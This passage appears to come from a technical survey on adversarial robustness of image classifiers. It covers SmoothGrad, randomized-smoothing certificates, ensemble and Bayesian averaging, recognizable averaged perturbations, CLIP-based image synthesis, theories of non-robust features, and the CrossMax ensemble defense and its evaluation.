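Here f_c is the score for class c. On an ordinary ImageNet network, noise of about 10 to 20% of the image's brightness range produced pictures that followed the object much more closely than the raw gradient did. Using more than 50 copies made little difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged this by eye, and they acknowledge that the sharpening may have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

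*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) used the same average inside an attack. As the number of noisy copies in the average increased, one network's gradient came closer to that of a different network. The idealized model predicts this if averaging over noise isolates the shared part. Averaging also made the attacks transfer better. With a budget of 15/255 and 100 gradient computations per image, perturbations computed on a DenseNet121 fooled a ResNet152 on 50.1% of ImageNet images without averaging and on 80.6% with it.

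For one image, they also tried steps along the averaged gradient and along the part that averaging had removed. A small step in either direction changed the source network's prediction, but only the step along the averaged gradient changed a second network's prediction. In the experiment by He and colleagues, too, the removed part still worked on the network it came from.

Averaging over more samples does not remove all the noise. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces some of the remaining noise to noisy copies whose color values fall outside the valid range.

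SmoothGrad also has an exact connection to randomized smoothing. Because the distribution of the noise doesn't depend on the image,

∇ₓ E[ f(x + η) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(x + η) ]

The gradient of the smoothed classifier equals the average that SmoothGrad estimates for the unsmoothed network. The smoothed classifier comes with a provable robustness guarantee, but the base network alone has none and may have no robust accuracy. A picture of the averaged gradient therefore can't show which of the two is deployed.

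### Three places for data augmentation

The same reasoning applies to other forms of data augmentation, and the effect on robustness depends on where the random changes enter.

| Where the random changes enter | What they change | Effect on the picture | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The network's weights | Can make even a single gradient cleaner | Can improve it |
| Prediction | The classifier, which now averages over copies | The attacker's gradient becomes an average | Can improve it if the gradient shrinks |
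| The attack | Only the perturbation | The attacker's gradient becomes an average | None |

Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images made the gradients look sharper, as did averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image. Combining the two gave the sharpest pictures.

All three often occur together, as in the smoothing experiment by Kaur and colleagues. A single random gradient is unreliable, so a competent attack on any randomized defense has to average over many. This averaging, called expectation over transformation, is therefore the right way to test such a defense, but it also tends to make the perturbations look cleaner. An attacker who uses it on an undefended network may also get a recognizable picture.

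### What randomized smoothing guarantees

The shared part can be any size in the idealized model, but Gaussian smoothing limits it. Suppose the base network's score for a class always lies between 0 and 1, and let p(x) be its average over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Moving the image by δ changes Φ⁻¹(p(x)) by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The gradient of p therefore has length at most about 0.4/σ, whatever the base network.

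A perturbation δ can lower the top class's transformed score by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount. The runner-up therefore can't overtake the top class until ‖δ‖₂ reaches σ/2 times the gap between their transformed scores. This threshold is the smoothed classifier's certified radius.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) showed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that this radius is tight. Their version counts the base network's votes on many noisy copies of the input, and p₁ is the probability that a copy gets the winning class. Sampling gives a lower confidence bound p on p₁. If p is above one half, the runner-up's probability is at most 1 − p, and the radius simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

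For example, suppose σ is 0.25 and all 1,000 noisy copies get the same class. With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of that class is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.993) is about 2.46, the radius is 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62. No perturbation shorter than that can change the answer, which covers the usual CIFAR-10 L2 budget of 0.5.

The same guarantee is much weaker under L∞. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.74, nearly three times the radius of 0.62. The guarantee covers changes of only up to about 2.8/255 per value (0.62 divided by the square root of 3,072, the number of values in the image). For an ImageNet image, the limit is about 0.4/255. The classifier may resist larger L∞ changes in practice, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

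The guarantee also covers only whether the prediction stays the same, and a stable prediction can be wrong. It holds even for a base network never trained on noisy images, but such a network may misclassify most of the noisy copies, so smoothing normally needs noise in training as well. A higher σ can give larger radii but makes the classifier less accurate.

Horváth and colleagues obtained a modest but provable gain in robustness by using an ensemble as the base classifier for smoothing. Averaging the scores of 3 to 10 networks increased the average certified radius by 5 to 21% over the best single network on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The mean gap between the top class and its rivals stays about the same, but the gap varies less from one noisy copy to the next, so the ensemble assigns the winning class to more copies.

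### How much robustness averaging adds in practice

Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured a plain ensemble as a baseline for CrossMax, their own way of combining predictions. They took ten ResNet18 networks pretrained on ImageNet and finetuned them on CIFAR-10 without any defense. Then they ran two of AutoAttack's four attacks at a range of L∞ budgets. The ensemble was more robust than the individual networks at every budget, whether they combined the scores by mean or by median. But its robust accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew, to 4% at 4/255 with the median and about 0% at 8/255 with either method.

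These results fit the √N limit. If a typical image needs a change of 1/255 to fool one ordinary network, fooling an ensemble of ten independent networks would take a change of about 3/255 at most, and fooling an ensemble of correlated networks would take less. A plain ensemble can therefore look much better than a single network at a very small perturbation budget and still fail completely at the standard budget.

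In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling* (2021), Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues averaged one network's scores over an image, its mirror image and slightly shifted crops. They fixed the crops in advance, so the classifier had no randomness that could mask its gradients, and tested it with the full AutoAttack.

| Network | Budget (L∞) | Robust accuracy without averaging | With averaging |
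|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 16.18% | 29.81% |
| Undefended, CIFAR-100 | 2/255 | 0.72% | 1.68% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.11% | 55.49% |
| Strongest defense tested, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 63.29% | 64.55% |
| Feature Denoising, ImageNet | 16/255 | 4.23% | 6.44% |

(CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. Feature Denoising is a form of adversarial training with an altered network.)

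The gain of 13.63 points for the undefended CIFAR-10 network is large, but Pérez and colleagues had to measure it at a budget of 2/255 because attacks at the standard budget reduce such networks' accuracy to about 0%. Across seven defended CIFAR-10 networks, the average gain at 8/255 was 2.04 points. The idealized model would predict a small gain there, since the gradients of adversarially trained networks already contain little noise for averaging to remove. However, the two results are hard to compare directly because the budgets differ.

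Adding more copies helped only if they were different enough. For TRADES, adding the mirror image raised robust accuracy by 1.70 points, while adding four crops raised it by only 0.23. Errors on a slightly shifted crop are probably close to those on the original, so averaging cancels less of them. The pattern was weaker on ImageNet, where the mirror image and four crops each added about one point under a simpler attack.

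The network must also have been trained on the transformations used for averaging. When Pérez and colleagues added blurred copies, which were not part of TRADES training, robust accuracy fell by between 2.90 and 7.40 points. When they trained a version of TRADES without crops and then averaged over crops at prediction time, robust accuracy fell from 48.64% to between 41.39% and 47.04%. Averaging more predictions can therefore make a classifier less robust, because the idealized model's assumption that the gap stays the same is false if the network classifies the extra copies poorly.

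### The dispute over Bayesian averaging

The boldest claims for averaging concern Bayesian neural networks. Training one produces a probability distribution over possible weights, called the posterior, rather than a single set of weights. Predictions are then averaged over many networks drawn from the posterior.

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) proved that the averaged gradient becomes zero in an idealized limit. The proof assumes that natural images form a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. With unlimited data and large enough networks, every network in the posterior fits the data perfectly, so its loss is flat along the surface and its gradient can only point away from the surface. If the prior favors no particular weights, every network whose gradient points one way off the surface has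 an equally probable counterpart whose gradient points the opposite way, so the gradients cancel when averaged.

In the idealized model, this means that s is zero and the limit m/‖s‖ disappears. The average then contains nothing to recognize, so the theorem describes a defense that would work without any alignment. But the theorem concerns gradients at points on the surface, so it doesn't by itself rule out adversarial examples a short distance away, where the gradient may no longer be zero.

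Carbone and colleagues don't expect the result to extend to simpler kinds of ensemble, such as networks each trained on a different random sample of the data. Those networks differ along the surface, but the cancellation requires them to differ in directions that lead off it.

They tested Bayesian networks on small grayscale images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Exact Bayesian training is impossible for these networks, so they approximated it with either Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is accurate but takes a lot of computation, or variational inference, which takes less. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, accuracy on MNIST was 97.0% under PGD at a budget of 0.1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in a random direction reduced accuracy to 85.0%. Random changes reduced accuracy more than PGD did in three of the four combinations of dataset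 and training method.

Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradients had vanished, as their theorem predicts. It is also a typical sign of gradient masking. The random changes were within the attack's budget, so they prove that PGD missed errors within that budget.

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the published code and found that the attack was faulty. Some scores were so large that numerical overflow turned their gradients into zeros. The code also applied softmax, the function that converts scores to probabilities, twice. And it averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, although the attacker's real target is the loss of the averaged prediction. If pᵢ is the probability that network i gives the correct class, and p̄ is the mean of these probabilities, the correct gradient is

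∇ₓ( −log p̄ ) = Σᵢ pᵢ · ∇ₓ( −log pᵢ ) / Σᵢ pᵢ

This weighted average puts most of its weight on the networks that still classify the image correctly. The simple average weights all networks equally, so it wastes part of the budget on those the attack has already fooled.

After Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, accuracy on MNIST under 40-step PGD was 2.19% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.07% for variational inference. They also trained three kinds of Bayesian ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which had robust accuracies between 4.2% and 5.3% at 8/255, compared with 4.7% for an ordinary ResNet-18.

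Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theorem, but their results suggest that practical Bayesian networks are too far from the limit for the cancellation to protect them. Because these networks average predictions over a posterior, in some cases using the best available approximation to it, the results are strong evidence that averaging doesn't make fragile networks robust at standard perturbation budgets.

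*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) found that small perturbations can also distort a Bayesian network's estimate of its own uncertainty, which people might otherwise use to detect an attack. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) adds simulated attacks to the training of Bayesian networks, so that their defense no longer relies on averaging alone.

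## Meaningful perturbations from ordinary networks

If averaging alone can make perturbations readable, it should work on fragile networks that nobody has tried to make robust. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested this on hundreds of ordinary ImageNet networks.

### Averaging over 270 networks

Menn and colleagues downloaded 274 pretrained networks with many different architectures and set four aside for testing. They chose ten images from each of 20 ImageNet classes, such as great white shark, pizza and ambulance. For each image and each of the other 270 networks, they made ten copies of the image with faint Gaussian noise added and computed an untargeted perturbation for each copy. They then averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each image. Their main attack was the basic iterative method (BIM), which is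 PGD without the random start, run for 50 steps within a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255. They also used Carlini–Wagner (CW) and DeepFool, two attacks designed to keep the perturbation as small as possible.

A perturbation from a single network, a ResNet-50, looked like static. In the averaged perturbations, people could make out the object in the photograph, for example by the outline of a shark. Menn and colleagues divided the 200 averaged BIM perturbations among four groups of twelve people, who chose the original photograph's class from the list of 20. Excluding the best and worst score in each group, the average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing.

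The researchers did not have the resources to test people on the single-network perturbations, so they used VGG-16, one of the test networks, instead. It named the right class for 5.5% of the single-network BIM perturbations and 56.0% of the averaged ones. For CW and DeepFool, averaging raised its accuracy from about 5% to 38.0%. A short list of very different classes makes the task easier, since a rough outline is enough to tell a shark from a pizza, but the perturbation must still contain that outline.

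Menn and colleagues then measured how much harm the perturbations did. To compare them at equal size, they kept only the sign of each entry and changed every color value by exactly 0.02. The table gives the accuracy of the four test networks under BIM.

| Test network | Clean images | Random changes of ±0.02 | Perturbation from ResNet-50 | Averaged perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN-Inception | 81.5% | 83.0% | 64.0% | 16.5% |
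| DenseNet-121 | 83.5% | 83.5% | 58.5% | 10.5% |
| VGG-16 | 79.0% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 83.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% |

Average accuracy fell from 81.8% on clean images to 63.3% under the single-network perturbations and 13.2% under the averaged ones. The two lower figures exclude ResNet-50, which the single-network attack targeted directly. ResNet-50's own perturbations fooled it on every image, while the averaged ones fooled it on fewer. This fits the earlier finding by He and colleagues that the network-specific part of a perturbation mostly fools the network it came from. Averaging removes much of that part, so the attack becomes slightly weaker against its original target and much stronger against other networks.

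Menn and colleagues tested the object and background parts of the perturbation separately, using a dataset that marks the pixels belonging to each object. Perturbing only the object reduced average accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. Perturbing only the background reduced it to between 60.6% and 69.0%, even though the background was larger. They conclude that recognizable features are critical to the attack, but they compared regions of the image rather than kinds of pattern. Networks classify largely by the object, so static confined to the object might also reduce accuracy more than static confined to the background. Repeating the test with single-network perturbations would help to show whether it does.

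Averaging also made the perturbations from different attack algorithms more similar. The perturbations that two algorithms computed for the same image had an average cosine similarity, measured on the object's pixels, of 0.13 to 0.31 for a single network and 0.43 to 0.64 after averaging.

The added noise could have caused these effects, so Menn and colleagues repeated the experiment without it, averaging one perturbation from each of the 270 networks. The outlines were still visible but less distinct, as expected with a tenth as many perturbations. The similarity between algorithms was 0.40 to 0.58, and perturbing only the object reduced accuracy to between 32.9% and 39.2%. Outlines also appeared with two attacks that don't use gradients but try random changes and keep the ones that work. These attacks required far more averaging, about 27,000 perturbations per image for one of them, so Menn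 and colleagues could test them on only a few dozen images.

### Masking and generation

The people in the test recognized the object already in the photograph. An untargeted attack lowers the score of the correct class. If g is the gradient of that score, adding −c·g to the image, for a small c, lowers the score by about c‖g‖². If the shared part of g looks like a frog, the perturbation is a faint negative of the frog, and adding it reduces the frog's contrast. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. In one example, DenseNet-121 classified a photograph as a tree frog with 87.5% confidence. Subtracting the frog-shaped pattern changed the classification to "African chameleon" with 81.0% confidence.

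Menn and colleagues reversed the sign of the masking perturbation before showing it to people, because it is a negative. They also avoided clipping the perturbed images to the valid color range, since clipping would have copied bright areas of the photograph into the perturbation. An object's outline might still reach the gradient directly from the image, even if the network has learned nothing about that kind of object. This is harder to exclude, but a control network with random weights could check for it.

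Targeted attacks add features of another class. Menn and colleagues call this the generation effect. When they attacked a picture of a Siamese cat toward "tiger", the averaged perturbation turned the fur and blue eyes orange and strengthened the stripes. A hen attacked toward "cock" got a larger, redder crest and more colorful feathers. These changes are harder to explain as copies of the original image. But the evidence for them is weaker, because Menn and colleagues enlarged the perturbations for display and did not test whether people recognized the new class.

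The experiments use closely related classes because averaging perturbations across networks works poorly for unrelated ones. The obvious way to turn a hen into a cock is to enlarge the crest, and many networks produce perturbations that do this. There are many ways to turn a car into a snake, and the perturbations differ from network to network. If the networks were split evenly among ten unrelated ways, the average would overlay ten pictures, each at a tenth of its strength, and people may recognize none of them. The same ensemble could therefore seem aligned in a test that perturbs hens toward cocks but not in one that perturbs cars toward snakes.

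The 270 networks stayed the same throughout these experiments, but the perturbations became easier to read and, at the same size, more damaging to networks the attacker had not used. Someone who saw only the two sets of pictures might wrongly guess that the static came from a fragile model and the sharks and frogs from a robust one. A readable perturbation is therefore poor evidence that any of the models is robust when the attack averages over many of them. The experiment doesn't show how to interpret a readable perturbation from a single network without averaging.

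### Changing only the attack

Meaningful perturbations don't require averaging over models. Fort and Lakshminarayanan obtained both static and a recognizable picture from CLIP, a type of model that converts images and text into vectors so that an image and a fitting caption have high cosine similarity. They started with a plain gray image and adjusted it to match the caption "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed", then added one technique at a time to the attack.

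| Attack | Resulting image |
|---|---|
| Plain perturbation at full resolution | Noise |
| With random pixel noise | A hint of structure, still mostly noise |
| With random shifts as well | Recognizable shapes of Cambridge buildings |
| With all resolutions from 1×1 to 224×224 as well | A fully recognizable picture |

Random noise and shifts make the attack average over altered copies of the image, as in SmoothGrad. The last technique works differently. The attacker writes the perturbation P as a sum of layers, from a single block of color to a full-resolution image, and adjusts them all at once:

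P = Σᵣ Uᵣ Pᵣ

Here Pᵣ is a layer of r by r pixels and Uᵣ enlarges it to full size. If g is the gradient with respect to the full-size image, a step of size α changes the image by

α · Σᵣ Uᵣ Uᵣᵀ g

For each coarse pixel, Uᵣᵀ adds up the gradient over the area that the pixel covers. A gradient that is consistent across a broad patch of sky builds up in many layers, while one that alternates like a fine checkerboard cancels out in all but the most detailed layers. The full-resolution layer alone still lets the attacker produce any image, but the steps now strongly favor smooth, large-scale patterns.

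This preference can make a picture look more natural even if the model's gradient is unchanged. But it contains no information about Cambridge, so the information needed to produce the buildings must come from CLIP. The final picture therefore shows that CLIP has learned what such buildings look like. CLIP also gives high scores to images that mean nothing to people, as the static from the plain attack shows.

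*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) developed this method into an image generator. At each of 100 steps, it averaged gradients over three CLIP models and over 32 copies of the image, altered with random noise and shifts of up to 56 pixels. Optimizing the pixels directly gave noise. Adding the altered copies and the extra models gave some structure but no coherent scene, and also optimizing at multiple resolutions gave natural-looking pictures of volcanoes, city skylines and national flags. The altered copies and the multiple resolutions were both necessary, but a single CLIP model was sufficient, and using three improved the pictures only marginally.

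Fort and Whitaker speculate that a model's ability to generate images could be a proxy for its robustness. Their results make it unlikely that this ability alone shows that a model is robust, because they generated the images with CLIP models, which small perturbations can easily fool. They also found that some CLIP models were particularly bad at generating images for no obvious reason, so success depends on something besides the attack.

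When the attack stays the same, image quality may still be evidence of robustness. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) compared ordinary and robust CLIP models by generating images from text, using 32 randomly altered views of the image at each step. Even the ordinary model produced recognizable images, so recognizability did not distinguish it from the robust models, but the robust models' images were better and had much less fine-grained noise.

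### The same kind of model without these techniques

Salvatore and colleagues used a much simpler attack on CLIP. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the image's similarity to a caption reached 0.6, without random shifts or multiple resolutions. This threshold is high, since real photographs reach only about 0.3 for vague captions and random noise about 0.25. For captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", every image they show looks like noise.

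They also used a meaningless control caption, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The attack reached the threshold for this caption too, and the images again looked like noise. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that the images for each caption, real or gibberish, varied in more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible independent directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of a single kind of scene. An image can therefore get a very high CLIP score without containing anything meaningful.

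Some of the noise in these images is probably left over from the random start. The random start can't explain all of it, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan's plain attack started from uniform gray and also ended in noise. Both teams attacked CLIP models, and Fort and Whitaker used the same architecture and size as Salvatore and colleagues (ViT-B/32). Whether the result is a city or static seems to depend mainly on the attack. Running the full method on the gibberish caption would be useful, because a coherent picture of nothing in particular would show how much of the natural look comes from the method itself.

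### Earlier work on feature visualization

Most of these techniques come from feature visualization, in which researchers search for an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron, layer or class. They had the same problem with noise. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) explains that an unrestricted search tends to produce noisy images with nonsensical fine patterns. It adds that small random shifts, rotations and rescaling, combined with a penalty on fine detail, greatly improve the images. However, the penalty also suppresses real features such as edges.

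Random shifts, or "jitter", date from 2015, three years before Tsipras and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) defines the objective as an average over all shifts and draws a new random shift at each step, much as expectation over transformation does. According to the paper, jitter makes images crisper because the early layers of a convolutional network shrink the image a great deal, and shifting it interpolates between pixels during backpropagation. Some of the static may therefore come from the way networks process pixel grids. Even with jitter, the images still have unnatural colors and repeated fragments that don't form a sensible whole, according to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016).

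When the early comparisons found only noise in perturbations from ordinary networks, feature visualization researchers were already getting recognizable images from such networks by changing the search method.

### What averaging removes

There are at least three accounts of what the static consists of, and they make different predictions about averaging.

Menn and colleagues attribute the meaningless look of a single ordinary network's perturbations mostly to noise in its gradient, combined with incomplete features. Each network has learned only some of what identifies a shark, so averaging the gradients of many networks cancels the noise and combines the features. They suggest that adversarial training has a similar effect inside a single network. Suppose two pixels always have equal values in natural images. A linear classifier's output on those images then depends only on the sum of the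 two pixels' weights, so weights of 10 and −8 work exactly as well as 1 and 1. But the first pair has a length of 12.8 and the second 1.4, so an attacker who changes the pixels separately has much more influence over the first. Adversarial training favors short gradients and therefore weights of 1 and 1, which also make the gradient look smoother.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the apparent noise contains real information. They call a feature useful if it helps predict the correct class. Let φ_y(x) be the amount of evidence that a feature finds in image x for the correct class y. The feature is useful at level ρ if

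E[ φ_y(x) ] ≥ ρ

and robustly useful at level γ if it still helps after the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[ min over δ of φ_y(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second for any useful γ. For example, it could be a faint texture that is more common in pictures of dogs but that an attacker can easily add to a picture of a cat.

In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed training images toward other classes and relabeled each image with its target class. To people, the new dataset looked mislabeled, with cats called dogs, for example. Yet networks trained on it performed well on ordinary test images, so the perturbations must have contained something that predicts the real classes. As a partial alternative explanation, Menn and colleagues propose that the perturbations contained hidden features that people could recognize after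 averaging. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) takes a position between the two, proposing that some non-robust features look meaningless alone but are entangled with patterns that people use, so they may be more interpretable than perturbations make them appear.

If non-robust features are properties of the data, many networks should learn the same ones. Averaging across the networks would then keep these features, so most of what it removes must be something else.

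Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, offer a candidate they call adversarial bugs, which are perturbations that exploit a blind spot of one network instead of a feature of the data. To identify these bugs, they trained four more networks with the attacked network's architecture but different random starting weights, and measured how far a perturbation changed the four networks' average prediction. They scaled this change so that 1 corresponds to the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A value near 0 means that the perturbation fooled the attacked network but barely affected the others.

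For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, a sizable share of the successful attacks at small budgets were bugs. At larger budgets, most successful attacks also changed the other networks' predictions. Adversarially trained networks resisted bugs well at small budgets, and it took a budget of about 32/255 to manipulate the shared features enough for an attack to succeed.

Crawford and colleagues also randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recolored the perturbed images, using the same changes as in training. Ordinary PGD perturbations at 16/255 kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Perturbations designed not to fool other networks kept it only 3.9% of the time, and in 85.7% of cases the network returned to the original label. This may help explain why adding random shifts to an attack works almost like adding more models. A perturbation that relies on one network's weakness tends to fail when the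 image moves, so an attack that has to succeed on many shifted copies must find a sturdier perturbation. People can't necessarily recognize anything in a sturdier perturbation, though, and most of the PGD perturbations that passed this test may still have looked like noise.

The third account is about how networks store information. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. It can do this by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. If feature i overlaps with the target feature by εᵢ and the attacker raises it by δᵢ, the target changes by

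Σᵢ δᵢ εᵢ

If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1 and each increases by 0.1, each contributes only 0.01, but together they raise the target by 1. The perturbation would look like static because it combines traces of many features that are connected only by their overlap with the target inside the network.

In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis could control the amount of superposition, and more of it generally made the networks easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in a real image classifier, so the evidence there is indirect. Using a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features, they found that PGD raised the number of active features in the last stage of an ImageNet ResNet18 from about 126 to 351. We would expect this increase if the attack works through many small overlaps, but it doesn't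 show how much of the network's vulnerability comes from them.

Averaging would cancel this interference if every network arranged its features differently. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that networks trained on similar data develop similar arrangements. In their artificial task, the share of attacks that transferred from one network to another rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements became more alike. Some interference could therefore remain after averaging over any number of networks.

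These accounts can all be partly true. Crawford and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on what averaging removes, since they measured whether other networks responded to the same perturbation. But their method can't show why a network has a blind spot, and interference specific to one network would also count as a bug. It also doesn't identify which shared features people would recognize.

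### Shared features that stay unreadable

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that combining networks doesn't always produce a recognizable image. A metamer is an image that looks different from a reference photograph but produces nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network. Lukas and colleagues started from an almost uniform gray image and adjusted it to match the photograph's activity in several networks in turn, ten steps at a time.

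Images made with late layers of a single ordinary network were unrecognizable, but using four ordinary convolutional networks made them recognizable. Four ordinary vision transformers produced images that were neither natural-looking nor recognizable, while four robust transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified. Lukas and colleagues scored recognizability with about 25 other networks rather than people, so these results are weaker evidence about human perception than the test by Menn and colleagues.

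The ordinary transformers may still contain something recognizable despite their failure. All the CLIP models in Fort and Whitaker's main experiments were vision transformers, and one alone could generate coherent pictures. Those models were trained differently, and the attack used random shifts, noise and multiple resolutions, which the metamer method did not. A noisy result can therefore mean that the search was too simple to find what the network has learned.

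## An ensemble defense with aligned perturbations, tested by stronger attacks

Using random noise, random shifts and several resolutions in an attack on an ordinary network can make the perturbation interpretable. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan built the same three techniques into a classifier. The classifier appeared to be about as robust as the best adversarially trained networks, and attacks on it produced recognizable objects. Stronger attacks later removed most of the measured robustness.

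### Four noisy copies of each image

The defense makes four copies of a CIFAR image, at 32×32, 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels, and enlarges the smaller ones back to full size. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels in each direction, and makes small random changes to its contrast and color. It then stacks the copies, so the network receives 12 color channels instead of three and classifies all four at once. The idea came from the human eye, which constantly makes small involuntary movements and sees less detail away from the center of gaze.

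Fort and Lakshminarayanan started with a ResNet152, a large convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. They replaced its first layer to accept 12 channels and its last layer to output the CIFAR classes, then trained it on unattacked images. The network became robust only at a low learning rate, although it could still reach good clean accuracy at higher rates. Robust accuracy peaked early in training and then declined.

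### Combining layers with CrossMax

The other half of the defense uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a separate linear classifier on the output of every layer of a CIFAR-10 network, then attacked the network's final prediction at 8/255. The attack fooled the classifiers on the last few layers, but most of those on earlier layers still identified the original object. Attacks on early, middle or late layers also mostly affected classifiers in the same part of the network.

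This suggests that fooling many layers is harder than fooling one. But each of these attacks targeted only one layer, so the experiment doesn't show how much harder it is.

In a plain average of the layers' scores, one layer with an extreme score can outvote all the rest, so an attacker can concentrate on that layer. CrossMax is meant to prevent this. Let zₙ,c be the score that layer n gives class c. CrossMax has three steps:

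1. aₙ,c = zₙ,c − max over classes of zₙ,c
2. bₙ,c = aₙ,c − max over layers of aₙ,c
3. final score of class c = median over layers of bₙ,c

The first step shifts each layer's scores so that its highest is 0, which stops a layer from gaining influence by scoring every class highly. The second step shifts each class's scores so that its highest across layers is 0, which stops a class from winning because of one layer's high score. The third step takes each class's median score across layers. For layers of a single network, which differ in quality, Fort and Lakshminarayanan use the third-highest score instead.

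Suppose three layers classify a picture of a cat, and an attack has badly fooled layer C. Each cell lists the scores for cat, dog and truck, in that order.

| Layer | Raw scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, 0 | 0, −2, −5 | 0, −2, −2 |
| B | 4, 3, 1 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, −1, 0 |
| C | 2, 12, 1 | −10, 0, −11 | −10, 0, −8 |

The mean of the raw scores is 3.7 for cat, 6.0 for dog and 0.7 for truck, so averaging gives "dog". The medians after step 2 are 0 for cat, −1 for dog and −2 for truck, so CrossMax gives "cat". Even if the attacker raises layer C's dog score from 12 to 100, the medians stay the same.

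CrossMax can also combine separate networks. A plain ensemble of the ten undefended ResNet18 networks kept 4% robust accuracy at 4/255, and CrossMax raised this to 22%. Using only the second step of CrossMax, or doing it before the first, gave 0%.

### The claimed robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defense against perturbations of up to 8/255, using a version of AutoAttack made for randomized models. A "self-ensemble" combines the layers of one network, and the strongest model combines three self-ensembles from separate training runs.

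| Model, no adversarial training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-resolution network alone | 89.17% | 41.44% | 65.70% | 25.00% |
| Self-ensemble | 87.14% | 53.12% | 65.71% | 46.29% |
| Three self-ensembles | 90.20% | 71.88% | 67.71% | 48.16% |

The best adversarially trained networks at the time scored 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. If the defense's reported figures were right, it nearly matched those networks on CIFAR-10 and beat them on CIFAR-100 without training on any attacked images. With a little adversarial training added, its reported figures rose to 78.13% and 51.28%, ahead of those networks on both datasets.

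One reason for caution in the results was a fourth model, which used CrossMax to combine three snapshots of the four-resolution network, taken after each of the last three passes through the training data. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 67.97%, compared with 41.44% for the network alone. Snapshots taken so close together should make nearly the same mistakes, so combining them should not add much robustness. The gain of more than 26 points suggests that CrossMax was interfering with the attack.

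Another was the gap between two accuracy figures for the strongest CIFAR-100 model. Its accuracy fell to 37.32% while the attack was running, but its reported robust accuracy was 48.16%. The higher figure probably comes from classifying the perturbed images again with new random changes. That is a sensible way to score a randomized classifier, but it also means that many perturbations worked for one random draw and failed on the next. An attack designed to find perturbations that work more reliably across draws might have done better.

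The final test also consisted of two gradient-based attacks. The randomized version of AutoAttack omits the standard version's gradient-free attack, a useful check for gradient masking, though that attack was used in tests during development. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 128 images, so 71.88% means 92 were classified correctly.

### Images grown from gray

The pictures were at least as persuasive as the numbers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a uniform gray image and used the four-resolution network's gradients to take 400 steps toward a CIFAR-100 class. The results were recognizable as apples, girls and other classes. They published four images for each of the 100 classes rather than only a few examples.

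The same procedure produced noise for an ordinary ResNet152. For the leading adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, it produced what they call "suggestive patterns, but not real images". An apple generated from their own network was also classified as an apple by the other two, but the images generated from those two were classified as intended only by the network they came from.

Attacks that started from photographs changed existing features in ways that made sense. With changes of up to 128/255, an added edge divided a pear into two apples, a white cloud became the snow on a mountain, and an elephant turned green and spiky as the attack changed it into a dinosaur. At 64/255, which is still a very large change, parts of a bicycle frame became the body of a snake.

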